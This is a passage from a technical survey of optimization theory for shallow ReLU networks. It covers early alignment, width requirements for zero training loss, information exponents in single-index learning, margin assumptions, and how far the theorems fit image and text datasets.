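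Correlation between the inputs determines how many different directions the neurons keep. If the inputs are orthogonal, a neuron that turns towards one example doesn't change the sign of its response to the others. Neurons that start active on different sets of examples therefore keep different directions, and there are on the order of $2^n$ such directions. If the inputs are positively correlated and their labels are positive, turning towards one example also raises the neuron's response to the rest. The neuron becomes active on more examples, and all the neurons of that sign can end up pointing the same way.

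Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved that this can prevent interpolation at any width. Their example needs only three points in two dimensions. The following one satisfies their assumptions (the second coordinate is always 1 and acts as a bias):

| Input | Label | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $(-0.9,\,1)$ | 1 | 0.7 |
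| $(0,\,1)$ | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| $(0.9,\,1)$ | 1 | 0.7 |

Two ReLU neurons could fit these labels, one rising to the left and one to the right. But all the neurons with positive output weights that are active on any of the points turn to a single direction, in which they are active on all three. They then act as one neuron that is linear on the data, and converge to the least-squares line, which here is flat at 0.7. Adding a neuron active only on the right-hand point would still reduce the loss, but no existing neuron points that way any more. Adding a neuron with a negative output weight would not reduce the loss, whatever its direction.

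The starting scale has to be below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the width, so the failure persists even with infinitely many neurons. This result does not contradict the lazy-regime theorems, which use larger starting weights. The failure also depends on the activation, since infinitely many neurons with a smooth activation keep covering all directions.

The failure on these correlated inputs also depends on output weights that start at least as large as the hidden weight vectors, which is essentially the condition that Dana and colleagues need for convergence on nearly orthogonal inputs. Without it, some output weights change sign during early alignment, neurons can move in new directions, and training fits all three points. Dropping the condition does not always prevent failure, however, because Boursier and Flammarion observed failures without it on another dataset.

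A larger dataset can produce the same collapse. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024), Boursier and Flammarion study labels that are a linear function of the input plus noise. Under special assumptions on the inputs, they prove that training from small weights ends close to the ordinary least squares solution, at any width, once $n$ is at least of order $d^3\log d$.

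They tested this with 10,000 neurons on Gaussian inputs in five dimensions, which their assumptions do not cover. The network interpolated small datasets but stopped at around 3,000 examples, although it had about 17 hidden weights per example. With 5,000 examples, 91% of the neurons lay close to the least-squares direction or its opposite, compared with 31% for 500 examples. When the network failed to interpolate, it ignored the noise and predicted new labels better.

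These theorems leave a wide gap. In 100 dimensions, ignoring constants, Dana and colleagues guarantee interpolation for about ten random examples, and Boursier and Flammarion prove failure above roughly five million. Their earlier paper conjectures that failures from small weights are common once $n$ exceeds order $d$. *Compressive Sensing*, an overview from August 2026, calls extending early-alignment results to ReLU networks with more than two layers "widely open".

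### Why random inputs need about $n^2$ dimensions

For independent, uniformly random unit vectors, the square of each inner product averages $1/d$. The matrix $E$ has $n(n-1)$ off-diagonal entries, so its squared Frobenius norm is about $n(n-1)/d$. The spectral norm of an $n\times n$ matrix is at least its Frobenius norm divided by $\sqrt n$, which gives

$$\|E\|\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{d}}.$$

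With labels of equal size, the condition $\|E\|<1/\sqrt n$ therefore requires $d$ to exceed about $n(n-1)$. Unequal labels multiply this threshold by the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest labels in absolute value. Dana and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it is enough for $d$ to be a constant times $n^2$ plus a smaller term that depends on the allowed failure probability.

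| Examples | Neurons, for $\varepsilon=0.01$ | Dimensions must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 32 | 756 |
| 55 | 35 | 2,970 |
| 10,000 | 56 | about $10^8$ |

The first two rows correspond to common image sizes: 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale (784 dimensions) and 32 by 32 pixels in colour (3,072 dimensions). Even if such images were as uncorrelated as random vectors, the theorem would cover at most about 28 greyscale images or 55 colour images. For 28 examples, it requires more neurons than examples. By a standard random-matrix estimate, $\|E\|$ is about $2\sqrt{n/d}$ when $n$ is much smaller than $d$. Using this estimate roughly halves both image limits and raises the last entry to $4\times10^8$.

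(The neuron counts treat the inputs as fixed. For random inputs, Dana and colleagues state a width of $8\log(n/\varepsilon)$, or 111 neurons for 10,000 examples, with $\varepsilon$ covering the draw of the inputs too. Splitting the failure probability equally between the inputs and the weights would bring this down to 59.)

The $n^2$ comes from a worst-case step in the proof. The interference on one example is a sum of about $n$ terms, each typically of size $1/\sqrt d$ when the errors are near 1. If their signs were random, the sum would be about $\sqrt{n/d}$. But the proof must also cover errors that line up with the correlations, which can make the sum about $n/\sqrt d$. For 10,000 examples in a million dimensions, the two sums are about 0.1 and 10, and the argument works only if the interference stays below 1. At the start, the errors of a network with near-zero output are just the labels,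 and there is no reason to expect them to line up with random inputs. Later errors depend on the inputs, so ruling out alignment at that stage would take a finer analysis. Lai and colleagues track the active and inactive examples separately, but they also need the dimension to be of order $n^2$.

### Training beyond the proven range

In practice, training succeeds with far more examples than the convergence theorem covers. In 100 dimensions, the theorem covers at most ten random examples. In the experiments of Dana and colleagues described in the first section, training succeeded with up to about 2,900, using about 39 neurons and random labels of both signs. Just above 2,900 examples, the networks still fitted almost everything, with a final loss of about 0.6% of its starting value.

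For networks with 30 neurons, the threshold grew in proportion to $d$ as $d$ ranged from 10 to 100. Dana and colleagues take this as a sign that a proof for $n$ proportional to $d$ is feasible, though they expect it to need new techniques. The success at 30 examples per dimension does not refute the conjecture about early alignment, because these networks started from weights of ordinary size.

Near the threshold, the networks had about 1.3 hidden weights per example, close to the parameter-count limit. In the theorem's own range, a network for 10,000 random examples has 56 neurons with $10^8$ inputs each, which gives 5.6 billion hidden weights, or 560,000 per example. Razborov's theorem for random inputs in 1,000 dimensions requires about 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms, which gives only ten million weights.

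The low-correlation condition makes the inputs linearly independent, so a linear function can fit any labels on them, and two ReLU neurons can represent that function. Many choices of weights fit the data, and the theorem shows that gradient flow finds one when started from random weights.

High input dimension is also harder to obtain than large width. Anyone training a network can add neurons, but the dataset determines the inputs. Appending zeros to every input can increase $d$ arbitrarily without changing any of the correlations between them.

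## Gaussian inputs with planted labels, and margin assumptions

The width bounds for random inputs must hold even for the worst labels. Planted labels, which are generated by a hidden rule, exclude those cases, so it is possible to prove that training recovers the rule as well as fitting the training data. Most such theorems assume standard Gaussian inputs, and they usually focus on the number of examples training needs more than on the width.

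### One neuron learning another

Around 2017, several papers studied small ReLU networks trained on labels from a hidden network of the same shape, called the teacher. Brutzkus and Globerson, for example, proved that gradient descent finds the teacher in polynomial time for a simple convolutional network with Gaussian inputs, although training the same network on arbitrary data is NP-hard.

The simplest case has one neuron, $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, learning another, $\sigma(v\cdot x)$, where $v$ has length 1. Suppose there are so many examples that averages over them equal expectations. A Gaussian distribution looks the same in every direction, so the expected loss can depend only on the length $r=\|w\|$ and the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $v$:

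$$\frac12\,\mathbb E\bigl(\sigma(w\cdot x)-\sigma(v\cdot x)\bigr)^2=\frac{1+r^2}{4}-\frac{r\,g(\theta)}{2\pi},\qquad g(\theta)=(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta+\sin\theta.$$

The gradient lies in the plane through $w$ and $v$:

$$\nabla L=\frac w2-\frac{1}{2\pi}\Bigl[(\pi-\theta)\,v+\sin\theta\,\frac wr\Bigr].$$

Gradient flow in $d$ dimensions therefore reduces to two equations,

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\frac r2+\frac{g(\theta)}{2\pi},\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\frac{(\pi-\theta)\sin\theta}{2\pi r}.$$

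The angle shrinks from every starting point except the one exactly opposite $v$. The length moves towards $g(\theta)/\pi$, which approaches 1 as the angle approaches 0, so $w$ converges to $v$. In high dimension, a random start is nearly perpendicular to $v$, and the angle then shrinks at a rate of about $1/(4r)$, which does not depend on the dimension.

Every nonzero $w$ is active on half of all Gaussian inputs, so a ReLU neuron cannot get stuck with zero gradient here, as it can when trained on a single input (see the first section). With $n$ examples, the average gradient differs from the expected one by about $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the argument works only if $n$ is at least a large constant times $d$.

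Slightly larger teachers can already cause trouble. Bao, Shehu and Liu (2023), in *Global Convergence Analysis of Local SGD for Two-layer Neural Network without Overparameterization*, study an input made of $k$ separate Gaussian patches. One weight vector responds to every patch, and output weights $a_1,\dots,a_k$ combine the responses. The expected loss now has a bad local minimum, where the weight vector points directly away from the teacher's. Whether training avoids it depends on the teacher's output weights $a_j^*$, through

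$$\alpha=\frac{\bigl(\sum_j a_j^*\bigr)^2}{k\sum_j (a_j^*)^2},$$

which is 1 when they are all equal and 0 when they cancel. For large $k$, and under further technical conditions, Bao and colleagues prove convergence to the teacher from almost every start in a bounded region when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.47. In their simulations, training succeeded in 61% of runs at $\alpha=1/64$, in 93% at $1/8$, and in all of them at $1/4$.

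### The information exponent

In a single-index model, the label depends on the input through one hidden direction, $y=f(v\cdot x)$, where $f$ is the link function. A multi-index model has a few hidden directions, $y=g(v_1\cdot x,\dots,v_r\cdot x)$. The ReLU teacher is a single-index model with the ReLU as its link function. Some other link functions are far harder to learn.

Hermite polynomials measure the difference. The first three are

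$$h_1(z)=z,\qquad h_2(z)=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_3(z)=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6}.$$

For a standard Gaussian $z$ they have mean zero and mean square 1, and they are uncorrelated with each other. For unit vectors $w$ and $v$, they also satisfy

$$\mathbb E\bigl[h_k(w\cdot x)\,h_k(v\cdot x)\bigr]=(w\cdot v)^k.$$

The information exponent $p$ is the smallest $k\ge1$ for which $f$ has nonzero correlation with $h_k$. At a random start, $w\cdot v\approx1/\sqrt d$, so the useful part of the expected gradient is only of order $(w\cdot v)^{p-1}\approx d^{-(p-1)/2}$.

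*Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) lists several examples. ReLU has exponent 1 because it correlates with $z$ itself, $z^2$ and $|z|$ have exponent 2, and $z^2e^{-z^2}$ has exponent 4. The last function is even, so its correlations with $h_1$ and $h_3$ vanish. Its correlation with $h_2$ is proportional to $\mathbb E[z^4e^{-z^2}]-\mathbb E[z^2e^{-z^2}]$. Up to a common constant factor, these expectations are the averages of $z^4$ and $z^2$ under a Gaussian with variance $\tfrac13$. Both averages equal $\tfrac13$, so the correlation with $h_2$ also vanishes.

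In 2021, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath worked out how many examples one-pass stochastic gradient descent needs to find the hidden direction. One-pass training uses each example for a single step and then discards it. Without constants, their results give:

| Link function | Exponent $p$ | Examples | For $d=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | $d$ | 1,000 |
| $z^2$ | 2 | $d\log d$ | 7,000 |
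| $z^2e^{-z^2}$ | 4 | $d^3$ | $10^9$ |

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, explain the power of $d$ in the required sample size by comparing signal with noise. The squared signal in the gradient is about $d^{-(p-1)}$, and the gradient from one example has squared length about $d$, so their ratio is about $d^{-p}$. Averaging over $n$ examples raises this ratio to $n\,d^{-p}$, which is the squared alignment between the averaged gradient and $v$. A random vector already has squared alignment $1/d$ with $v$, so the gradient is informative only if $n$ exceeds $d^{p-1}$.

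Extra width does not remove this requirement. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves that unmodified one-pass training needs at least order $d^{\max(p-1,1)}$ examples, up to logarithms, even if a one-hidden-layer network's width grows as any fixed power of $d$. The result uses the correlation loss, $-y\,f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the network's output. Earlier lower bounds applied to modified training, for instance with weights confined to a sphere or with adversarial noise in the gradients.

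The proof relies on the fact that every step adds a multiple of the current input to each neuron's weight vector. When the expected gradient is negligible, these additions behave like a random walk with no preferred direction, and the alignment with $v$ stays near $1/\sqrt d$. Training fails because the expected loss is almost flat around the starting weights, even if it has no bad local minima.

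### What reusing examples and transforming labels can change

About $d$ examples contain enough information to determine the hidden direction, so $d^{p-1}$ is a limit of the training method. One remedy is to transform the labels. Suppose $y=h_3(v\cdot x)$, which has information exponent 3. Cubing the labels gives them a correlation with $z=v\cdot x$:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(z^3-3z)^3z\bigr]=945-945+405-81=324.$$

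The exponent drops to 1, and the number of examples from order $d^2$ to order $d$.

The generative exponent $s$ is the lowest information exponent achievable by transforming the labels. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), it is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all other polynomials.

Training twice on the same example can have a similar effect without an explicit transformation. The first step moves $w$ by a multiple of $y_ix_i$, which shifts $w\cdot x_i$ by about $\eta d\,y_i$ times the slope of the activation. With a step size of order $1/d$, this shift is of order one. The second gradient then evaluates the activation at a point that depends on $y_i$, so it contains a nonlinear function of the label. In 2024, Lee and colleagues used this effect to train networks on polynomial single-index targets with about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

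For $z^2e^{-z^2}$, the generative exponent is also 4, so transforming the labels does not help. Chen and colleagues nevertheless reduce the number of examples from $d^3$ to $d^2$, or from $10^9$ to $10^6$ in 1,000 dimensions, using a gradient-based method that also perturbs the weights of a one-hidden-layer network during training. For any generative exponent $s$, the method recovers the hidden direction with order $\max(d,d^{s/2})$ examples, up to logarithms. If $v$ has only $k$ nonzero coordinates, with $k$ much smaller than $\sqrt d$, order $k^s$ examples are enough.

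This matches a known lower bound for statistical-query algorithms, which choose functions of the input and label and receive only their averages, each with a small error. The match applies to a specially designed training procedure; ordinary one-pass training is still subject to the $d^{p-1}$ requirement.

Hard link functions like $z^2e^{-z^2}$ are also fragile. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) points out that generative exponents above 2 require fine-tuning. For example, replacing $e^{-z^2}$ with $e^{-0.9z^2}$ breaks the cancellation and lowers both exponents to 2. However, the same paper finds that some even targets with exponent 2 become hard when the labels are very noisy.

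For even targets such as $z^2$, transforming the labels cannot remove the factor $\log d$. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, ask whether using all the examples at every step can. With the correlation loss and a quadratic neuron, full-batch training repeatedly multiplies $w$ by the matrix

$$A=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_ix_i^\top,\qquad \mathbb E A=I+2vv^\top,$$

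and rescales the result. It converges to the top eigenvector of $A$, which should be close to $v$. But a single example with a large label creates an eigenvalue of about $y_id/n$ of its own, and the largest of $n$ squared Gaussians is about $2\log n$. When $n$ is much smaller than $d\log d$, such outliers win, and $w$ ends up nearly perpendicular to $v$.

Capping the quadratic in both the target and the neuron removes the outliers. Kovačević and colleagues prove that full-batch training then finds a direction correlated with $v$ from order $d$ examples, while one-pass training on the same capped target still needs $d\log d$. Gradient descent with the squared loss and small starting weights recovers $v$ exactly in order $\log d$ steps.

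### Several hidden directions

Until recently, theorems for networks learning general multi-index targets required about $d^2$ examples. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first posted November 2025) reduced this to nearly $d$. The remaining factors grow more slowly than any fixed power of $d$, which is a weaker guarantee than "up to logarithms". The error on new inputs tends to zero as $d$ grows, so the network learns both the hidden directions and the target itself.

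The method trains the hidden layer first and the output weights afterwards. Near the start, training again repeatedly multiplies each neuron's weight vector by the matrix $\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i\,x_ix_i^\top$, where $\ell_i$ is the slope of the loss on example $i$ at zero output. The large eigenvalues of this matrix correspond to the hidden directions, and the smaller ones come from noise.

The number of steps matters because repeated multiplication shrinks the weaker signal direction as well as the noise, relative to the stronger direction. In an example with 1,000 dimensions, two hidden directions with eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, and noise eigenvalues of at most 0.3, a random weight vector starts with about 32 times as much noise as signal. After 10 multiplications, the noise is about 0.0002 times the component along the stronger direction, while the weaker component is still 0.11 times the stronger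 one. After 50 multiplications, the weaker component is only about 0.00001 times the stronger one, so every neuron points the same way and the network has effectively lost the second direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop training the hidden layer at an intermediate time.

The theorem covers polynomial targets of fixed degree and smooth activations with zero slope at the origin, which excludes ReLU. All the hidden directions must appear in the matrix from the start, with comparable eigenvalues, so the proof does not cover "staircase" targets, in which some directions become detectable only after training has found others.

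Learning a hidden direction also requires leaving the lazy regime. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) notes that order $d$ examples are enough to learn single-index targets efficiently, while fixed-kernel methods need infinite data to learn them to arbitrary precision. A lazy network behaves like a fixed-kernel method, so it can fit every training label and still predict poorly on new inputs.

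### How much depends on the Gaussian law

Much of this theory requires only that the input distribution be rotationally symmetric. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues, 2025) replaces Hermite polynomials with spherical harmonics and obtains sample sizes and running times for every such distribution. For some of them, the method that needs the fewest examples appears to differ from the fastest one, which never happens with Gaussian inputs.

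Their analysis also shows that the lengths of the inputs are useful, even though they contain no information about $v$. For labels $h_3(v\cdot x)$, the linear part of the label in the direction $v$ among inputs of length $r$ is proportional to $r^2/(d+2)-1$. It is positive for inputs that are slightly longer than usual and negative for shorter ones. These positive and negative contributions cancel over the whole dataset, but an algorithm that treats long and short inputs differently can still use the linear part.

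One-pass gradient descent barely uses the lengths of the inputs. Algorithms that ignore the lengths need at least order $d^s$ operations, while the best methods that use them need about $d^{s/2+1}$. These lower bounds are for statistical-query algorithms. For $s=4$ and 1,000 dimensions, the counts are roughly $10^{12}$ and $10^9$. Rescaling every input to length 1, which makes little difference in the width theorems, can therefore make learning much slower.

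The results of Joshi and colleagues cover only distributions with exact rotational symmetry. Their algorithms are spectral methods, tensor methods and gradient descent on a single neuron, so the results do not show that a full network would do as well.

A uniform draw from a cube lacks rotational symmetry, but its coordinates are independent. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025) cover such inputs in *Universality of High-Dimensional Scaling Limits of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They prove that, in the limit of high dimension, one-pass training follows the same path as with Gaussian inputs if the coordinates match the Gaussian mean and variance and have enough finite moments. The path consists of the lengths of the weight vectors, their inner products with each other and with the hidden directions, and any output weights.

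The reason is the central limit theorem. If no coordinate of $w$ is much larger than $1/\sqrt d$, then $w\cdot x$ is a sum of many small independent terms and is nearly Gaussian. The hidden directions must meet the same condition. For example, suppose every coordinate of $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $y=(v\cdot x)^2$. If $v$ is the first coordinate direction, every label is 1 and the data contain no information about $v$. If $v$ is instead spread evenly over all the coordinates, the labels vary almost as they would for Gaussian inputs. Gheissari and Jagannath prove a related failure for this target when the starting weights line up with a coordinate.

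Their main theorem also requires a smooth loss and a fixed number of neurons, and it covers only order $d$ steps. For exponents of 2 or more, that is too few steps for training from a random start to find $v$. Leaving the flat region then depends on random fluctuations, and they show that fluctuations around such resting points can differ from the Gaussian case.

### Small targets that stay hard

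Even exact Gaussian inputs do not make every small network learnable. Barzilai and Shamir consider the target $\sin(u\cdot x)$, where $u$ has length $\sqrt d$. Its information exponent is 1, but the exponent is a useful guide only when the length of $u$ stays fixed as $d$ grows. Here the sine oscillates so fast that its correlation with any direction is nearly zero. In 1,000 dimensions, the expected gradient for a neuron perpendicular to $u$ is at most about $10^{-216}$.

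For large enough $d$, one-pass training provably makes essentially no progress for $\exp(d^{1/3})$ steps, at any width polynomial in $d$. This holds even with sine activations, which would let a single neuron represent the target exactly. For a million dimensions, the bound is about $3\times10^{43}$ steps. Other kinds of algorithms can learn this target efficiently.

Other lower bounds cover whole classes of algorithms. A correlational query is a statistical query that can use the label only by multiplying it with a function of the input. Many forms of gradient descent with squared loss use the label only in this way. *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (Guo and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) cites earlier work showing that the complexity of learning a planted network with $k$ neurons from such queries grows at least as fast as $d^{ck}$ for some constant $c>0$.

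Guo and Vijayaraghavan study one ReLU neuron with a bias and noisy labels. No efficient correlational algorithm can guarantee an error within a constant factor of the best neuron's, but an algorithm that uses general statistical queries can. The difficulty arises when the bias is very negative, so that the neuron is rarely active. For a one-dimensional Gaussian $x$ and the neuron $\sigma(x-4)$, the average of label times input is about $+0.00003$. Suppose noise adds 0.0002 to the label whenever $x<0$. The noise has a mean square about 150 times smaller than that of the neuron's output, but it adds about $-0.00008$ to the average, making it negative. Gradient methods rely on such averages, so weak noise can send them in the wrong direction. Guo and Vijayaraghavan's algorithm first discards all examples with small labels, which a correlational query cannot do.

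Statistical-query lower bounds do not always carry over to actual gradient descent. A parity function indicates whether the number of ones among some hidden subset of bits is odd. No efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn parities, yet stochastic gradient descent can learn them with a specially constructed network. Barzilai and Shamir avoid this problem by analysing the training steps directly.

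### Margins and polylogarithmic width

For classification, a different restriction on the inputs and labels together reduces the width to a power of $\log n$. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) uses the network, starting weights and unit-length inputs of Du and colleagues. The labels are $\pm1$, and the paper replaces squared loss with the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, which is small whenever the output is large and has the right sign.

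Their assumption is that the infinite-width kernel can separate the classes. For every possible starting weight vector $w$, one must be able to choose a direction of movement $\bar v(w)$, of length at most 1, such that every example satisfies

$$y_i\,\mathbb E_w\bigl[\bar v(w)\cdot x_i\,\mathbf 1\{w\cdot x_i>0\}\bigr]\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

The margin $\gamma>0$ is at most $\tfrac12$. If a hyperplane through the origin separates the classes with margin $\gamma_0$, moving every neuron in the same direction gives $\gamma=\gamma_0/2$.

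With probability at least $1-3\varepsilon$, gradient descent then brings the average logistic loss down to $\tau$ if

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{65{,}536}{\gamma^8}\Bigl(\sqrt{2\log(4n/\varepsilon)}+\log(4/\tau)\Bigr)^2.$$

The width bound has a very large constant but grows very slowly with the number of examples $n$. For $\gamma=\tfrac14$ and $\varepsilon=\tau=0.01$, it gives a width of about $6\times10^{11}$ at $n=10{,}000$ and only 14% more at $n=1{,}000{,}000$.

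The proof still keeps the weights close to their initial values. It needs less width than the squared-loss proofs because it compares training with a single reference point, reached by moving each neuron along its chosen direction. Near that point, every example must keep a positive margin. This holds if, for each example, the fraction of neurons that switch between active and inactive is small compared with $\gamma$. Ensuring this for all $n$ examples at once increases the required width only logarithmically in $n$. The proof does not use the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix.

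If the margin holds for the whole data distribution, on the order of $1/(\gamma^4\tau^2)$ training examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for the network to misclassify at most a fraction $\tau$ of new inputs.

Random labels take most of this benefit away. Averaging the margin condition over the examples and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\gamma^2\ \le\ \frac{1}{n^2}\,y^\top H^\infty y.$$

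If the labels are independent coin flips, the off-diagonal terms cancel on average and the diagonal contributes $n/2$, so the right-hand side averages $1/(2n)$. The margin is therefore typically at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the factor $1/\gamma^8$ is at least of order $n^4$. Ji and Telgarsky state an upper bound of $1/\sqrt{20n}$ on the kernel margin with probability 0.9, but the constant must be larger, because orthonormal inputs have a kernel margin of exactly $1/\sqrt{2n}$ for all labels. For arbitrary labels on $\delta$-separated inputs, their results guarantee only $\gamma\ge\delta/(100n^3)$, which gives a width of order $n^{24}/\delta^8$, up to logarithms.

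Generating the labels by a rule does not ensure a practical width either. In the noisy XOR dataset, two coordinates determine the class and the other $d-2$ are random signs. The margin $\gamma$ is at least $1/(60d)$, and the dataset can contain up to $2^d$ examples, so $1/\gamma$ can be as small as order $\log n$. But in 1,000 dimensions with 10,000 examples, the formula gives a width of about $10^{45}$ neurons. Ji and Telgarsky also prove that with at most $\sqrt{d-2}/4$ neurons, which is 7 when $d = 1{,}000$, the linearized network fails with probability at least $\tfrac12$ to separate four suitably chosen examples.

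### XOR without a margin

With Gaussian inputs, the XOR problem $y=-\operatorname{sgn}(x_1x_2)$ has no margin. Moving $x_1$ from slightly below zero to slightly above it flips the label. The expectation in the margin condition varies continuously with the input, so it cannot be at least $\gamma$ on one side of zero and at most $-\gamma$ on the other.

Braun and Imaizumi (2026) prove in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* that a ReLU network can still learn this rule. They train both layers together by stochastic gradient descent, with fresh examples at every step. The number of examples is of order $d$ times a power of $\log d$, and the width is polynomial in $d$. For comparison, kernel methods need order $d^2$ examples for the noisy XOR dataset.

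In the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the neurons gather into four groups along the diagonals. Those with positive output weights turn towards $\pm(1,-1)$ and those with negative output weights towards $\pm(1,1)$. Individual neurons grow at different speeds, so the proof tracks the total size of each group. The four totals stay nearly equal by symmetry, and the resulting network's decision boundary is close to the two axes.

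The bound on the loss is weak because it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\log\log d}$. Ignoring the unknown constant, this is 0.72 for a thousand dimensions and 0.62 for a million. Inputs close to the boundary cause the slow rate. In high dimension, the network correctly classifies any input further than a fixed distance from both axes with high probability.

In experiments by Braun and Imaizumi, training also worked for some non-Gaussian inputs with the same symmetry between the four directions. However, flipping only 5% of the labels significantly reduced test performance. When they replaced the two axes with a sinusoidal boundary, the network learned only a linear approximation and then stopped improving.

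## Whether the theorems describe practical training

A convergence theorem can explain why a network reached zero training loss on a set of photographs only if the photographs meet the theorem's input assumption and the network is as wide as the theorem requires. The weights must also move during training as the proof describes, and the loss must fall at about the predicted speed. Because the theorems give only sufficient conditions, training may still succeed when one of these conditions fails, but its success then needs another explanation.

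### Image datasets

Of the assumptions on inputs, separation is the one that image data come closest to satisfying. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2024) report in *Memorization With Neural Nets* that the smallest angle between two MNIST images is about 0.17 radians. Because pixel values are never negative, no two images point in nearly opposite directions. Scaled to unit length, the digits are therefore separated with $\delta\approx0.17$.

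The resulting guarantee is still far from practical. The closest pair of training images alone keeps $\lambda_0$ below about 0.034, while the lower bound of Karhadkar and colleagues, ignoring its unknown constant, is about $3\times10^{-9}$. With 60,000 training images, a width of $n^2/\lambda_0^2$ is between $3\times10^{12}$ and $4\times10^{26}$ neurons.

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, measured the distance from each of 500 random training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, to its nearest neighbour in the training set. They concluded that all but a very small fraction had no very close neighbour. But $\lambda_0$ depends on the closest pair in the whole dataset, which a sample can miss. If 50 of the 50,000 training images had near-duplicates, a random sample of 500 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. The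 paper suggests removing such images and accepting errors on them, but the theorem then guarantees a fit only to the remaining images.

Raw photographs are also badly dispersed. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the three colour channels of CIFAR-10 have averages of about 0.49, 0.48 and 0.45 and standard deviations of about 0.25, 0.24 and 0.26. Consider the direction of a uniform image in the average colour. Its share of the total squared length of all the images is at least

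$$\frac{0.49^2+0.48^2+0.45^2}{0.49^2+0.48^2+0.45^2+0.25^2+0.24^2+0.26^2}\approx0.78.$$

One measure of a dataset's effective dimension is the total squared length of its inputs divided by $\|X\|^2$. It equals $d$ when the inputs spread evenly over all directions and 1 when they are all parallel. For raw CIFAR-10 it is at most 1.3, although each image has 3,072 coordinates. If the images have an average squared length of 1, $\|X\|^2$ is at least 39,000, compared with about 25 for random inputs. The ReLU width bound of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi contains $\|X\|^6$, so this difference alone multiplies the required width by about $4\times10^9$.

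Preprocessing partly fixes this. Training code usually subtracts the average colour, which removes most of the shared component. The images still do not resemble random vectors, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and a few broad patterns of light and dark account for much of the remaining variation. Whitening goes further and rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance. This reduces $\|X\|^2$ to its minimum of $n/d$, though rescaling the images to unit length afterwards can undo this. But whitening amplifies directions in which the images hardly differ, where noise may dominate, and it cannot separate two identical images.

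No such transformation can make CIFAR-10 satisfy the low-correlation condition of Dana and colleagues, which requires at least as many dimensions as examples. CIFAR-10 has 16 training images per dimension.

Lipschitz concentration is also doubtful for photographs. For inputs of length about $\sqrt d$, it allows the average pixel value to vary by only about $1/\sqrt d$. In 3,072 dimensions, that is about 2% of a typical pixel value, but photographs of snow and of night scenes differ in average brightness by far more. Giving every image the same average brightness would remove this particular violation.

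### Text

Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Many documents begin with the same word and continue differently, so the training data contains identical inputs with different labels, which zero-loss theorems have to exclude. Removing duplicate documents does not solve this, because different documents can still share an opening. Preprocessing the inputs does not solve it either, because identical inputs stay identical.

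Long contexts are usually distinct, but they can be very close together. Networks represent each token by a vector, which is random at the start of training. If the input is a list of 1,000 such vectors of equal length, two contexts that differ in a single token have a correlation of about 0.999 and are about 0.045 apart after scaling to unit length. Training also changes the token vectors, so a condition they satisfy at the start may fail later.

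### What $10^{15}$ neurons for 16 inputs means

Practical networks are much narrower than the theorems require. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, train a fairly typical network on CIFAR-10. It has five hidden layers of 512 ReLU neurons and about 2.6 million weights, or 53 per training image. Razborov's theorem, which covers only one hidden layer, requires about 70,000 neurons for 50,000 random inputs of the same dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms.

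Those omitted factors can be enormous. Zhu's computer-checked theorem states all of them, for a network of tanh neurons with fixed biases and paired starting weights. With unit-length inputs and labels of $\pm1$, its most demanding condition is

$$m>672^2\,\frac{n^4}{\lambda_0^4},$$

where $\lambda_0$ now refers to the tanh kernel with both layers trained. For 16 random inputs in 8 dimensions, Zhu estimates $\lambda_0$ at between 0.048 and 0.066 over ten draws of the inputs. The median value gives a width of $2.5\times10^{15}$ and the smallest gives $5.4\times10^{15}$. The parameter-count limit for this problem is two neurons.

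The inputs are random, but the theorem uses them only through $\lambda_0$, so their effect on the required width is easy to separate from that of the proof. At the smallest $\lambda_0$, the constant contributes a factor of about 450,000, $n^4$ contributes 66,000, and $1/\lambda_0^4$ contributes 180,000. Orthogonal inputs, the best possible case, raise $\lambda_0$ to about 0.86 and reduce the last factor to about 2, but the required width is still about $5\times10^{10}$. Better inputs can therefore reduce the required width in this theorem by at most a factor of 100,000. A proof that used dispersion might also lower the power of $n$, but with only 16 inputs the constant would still be the larger factor.

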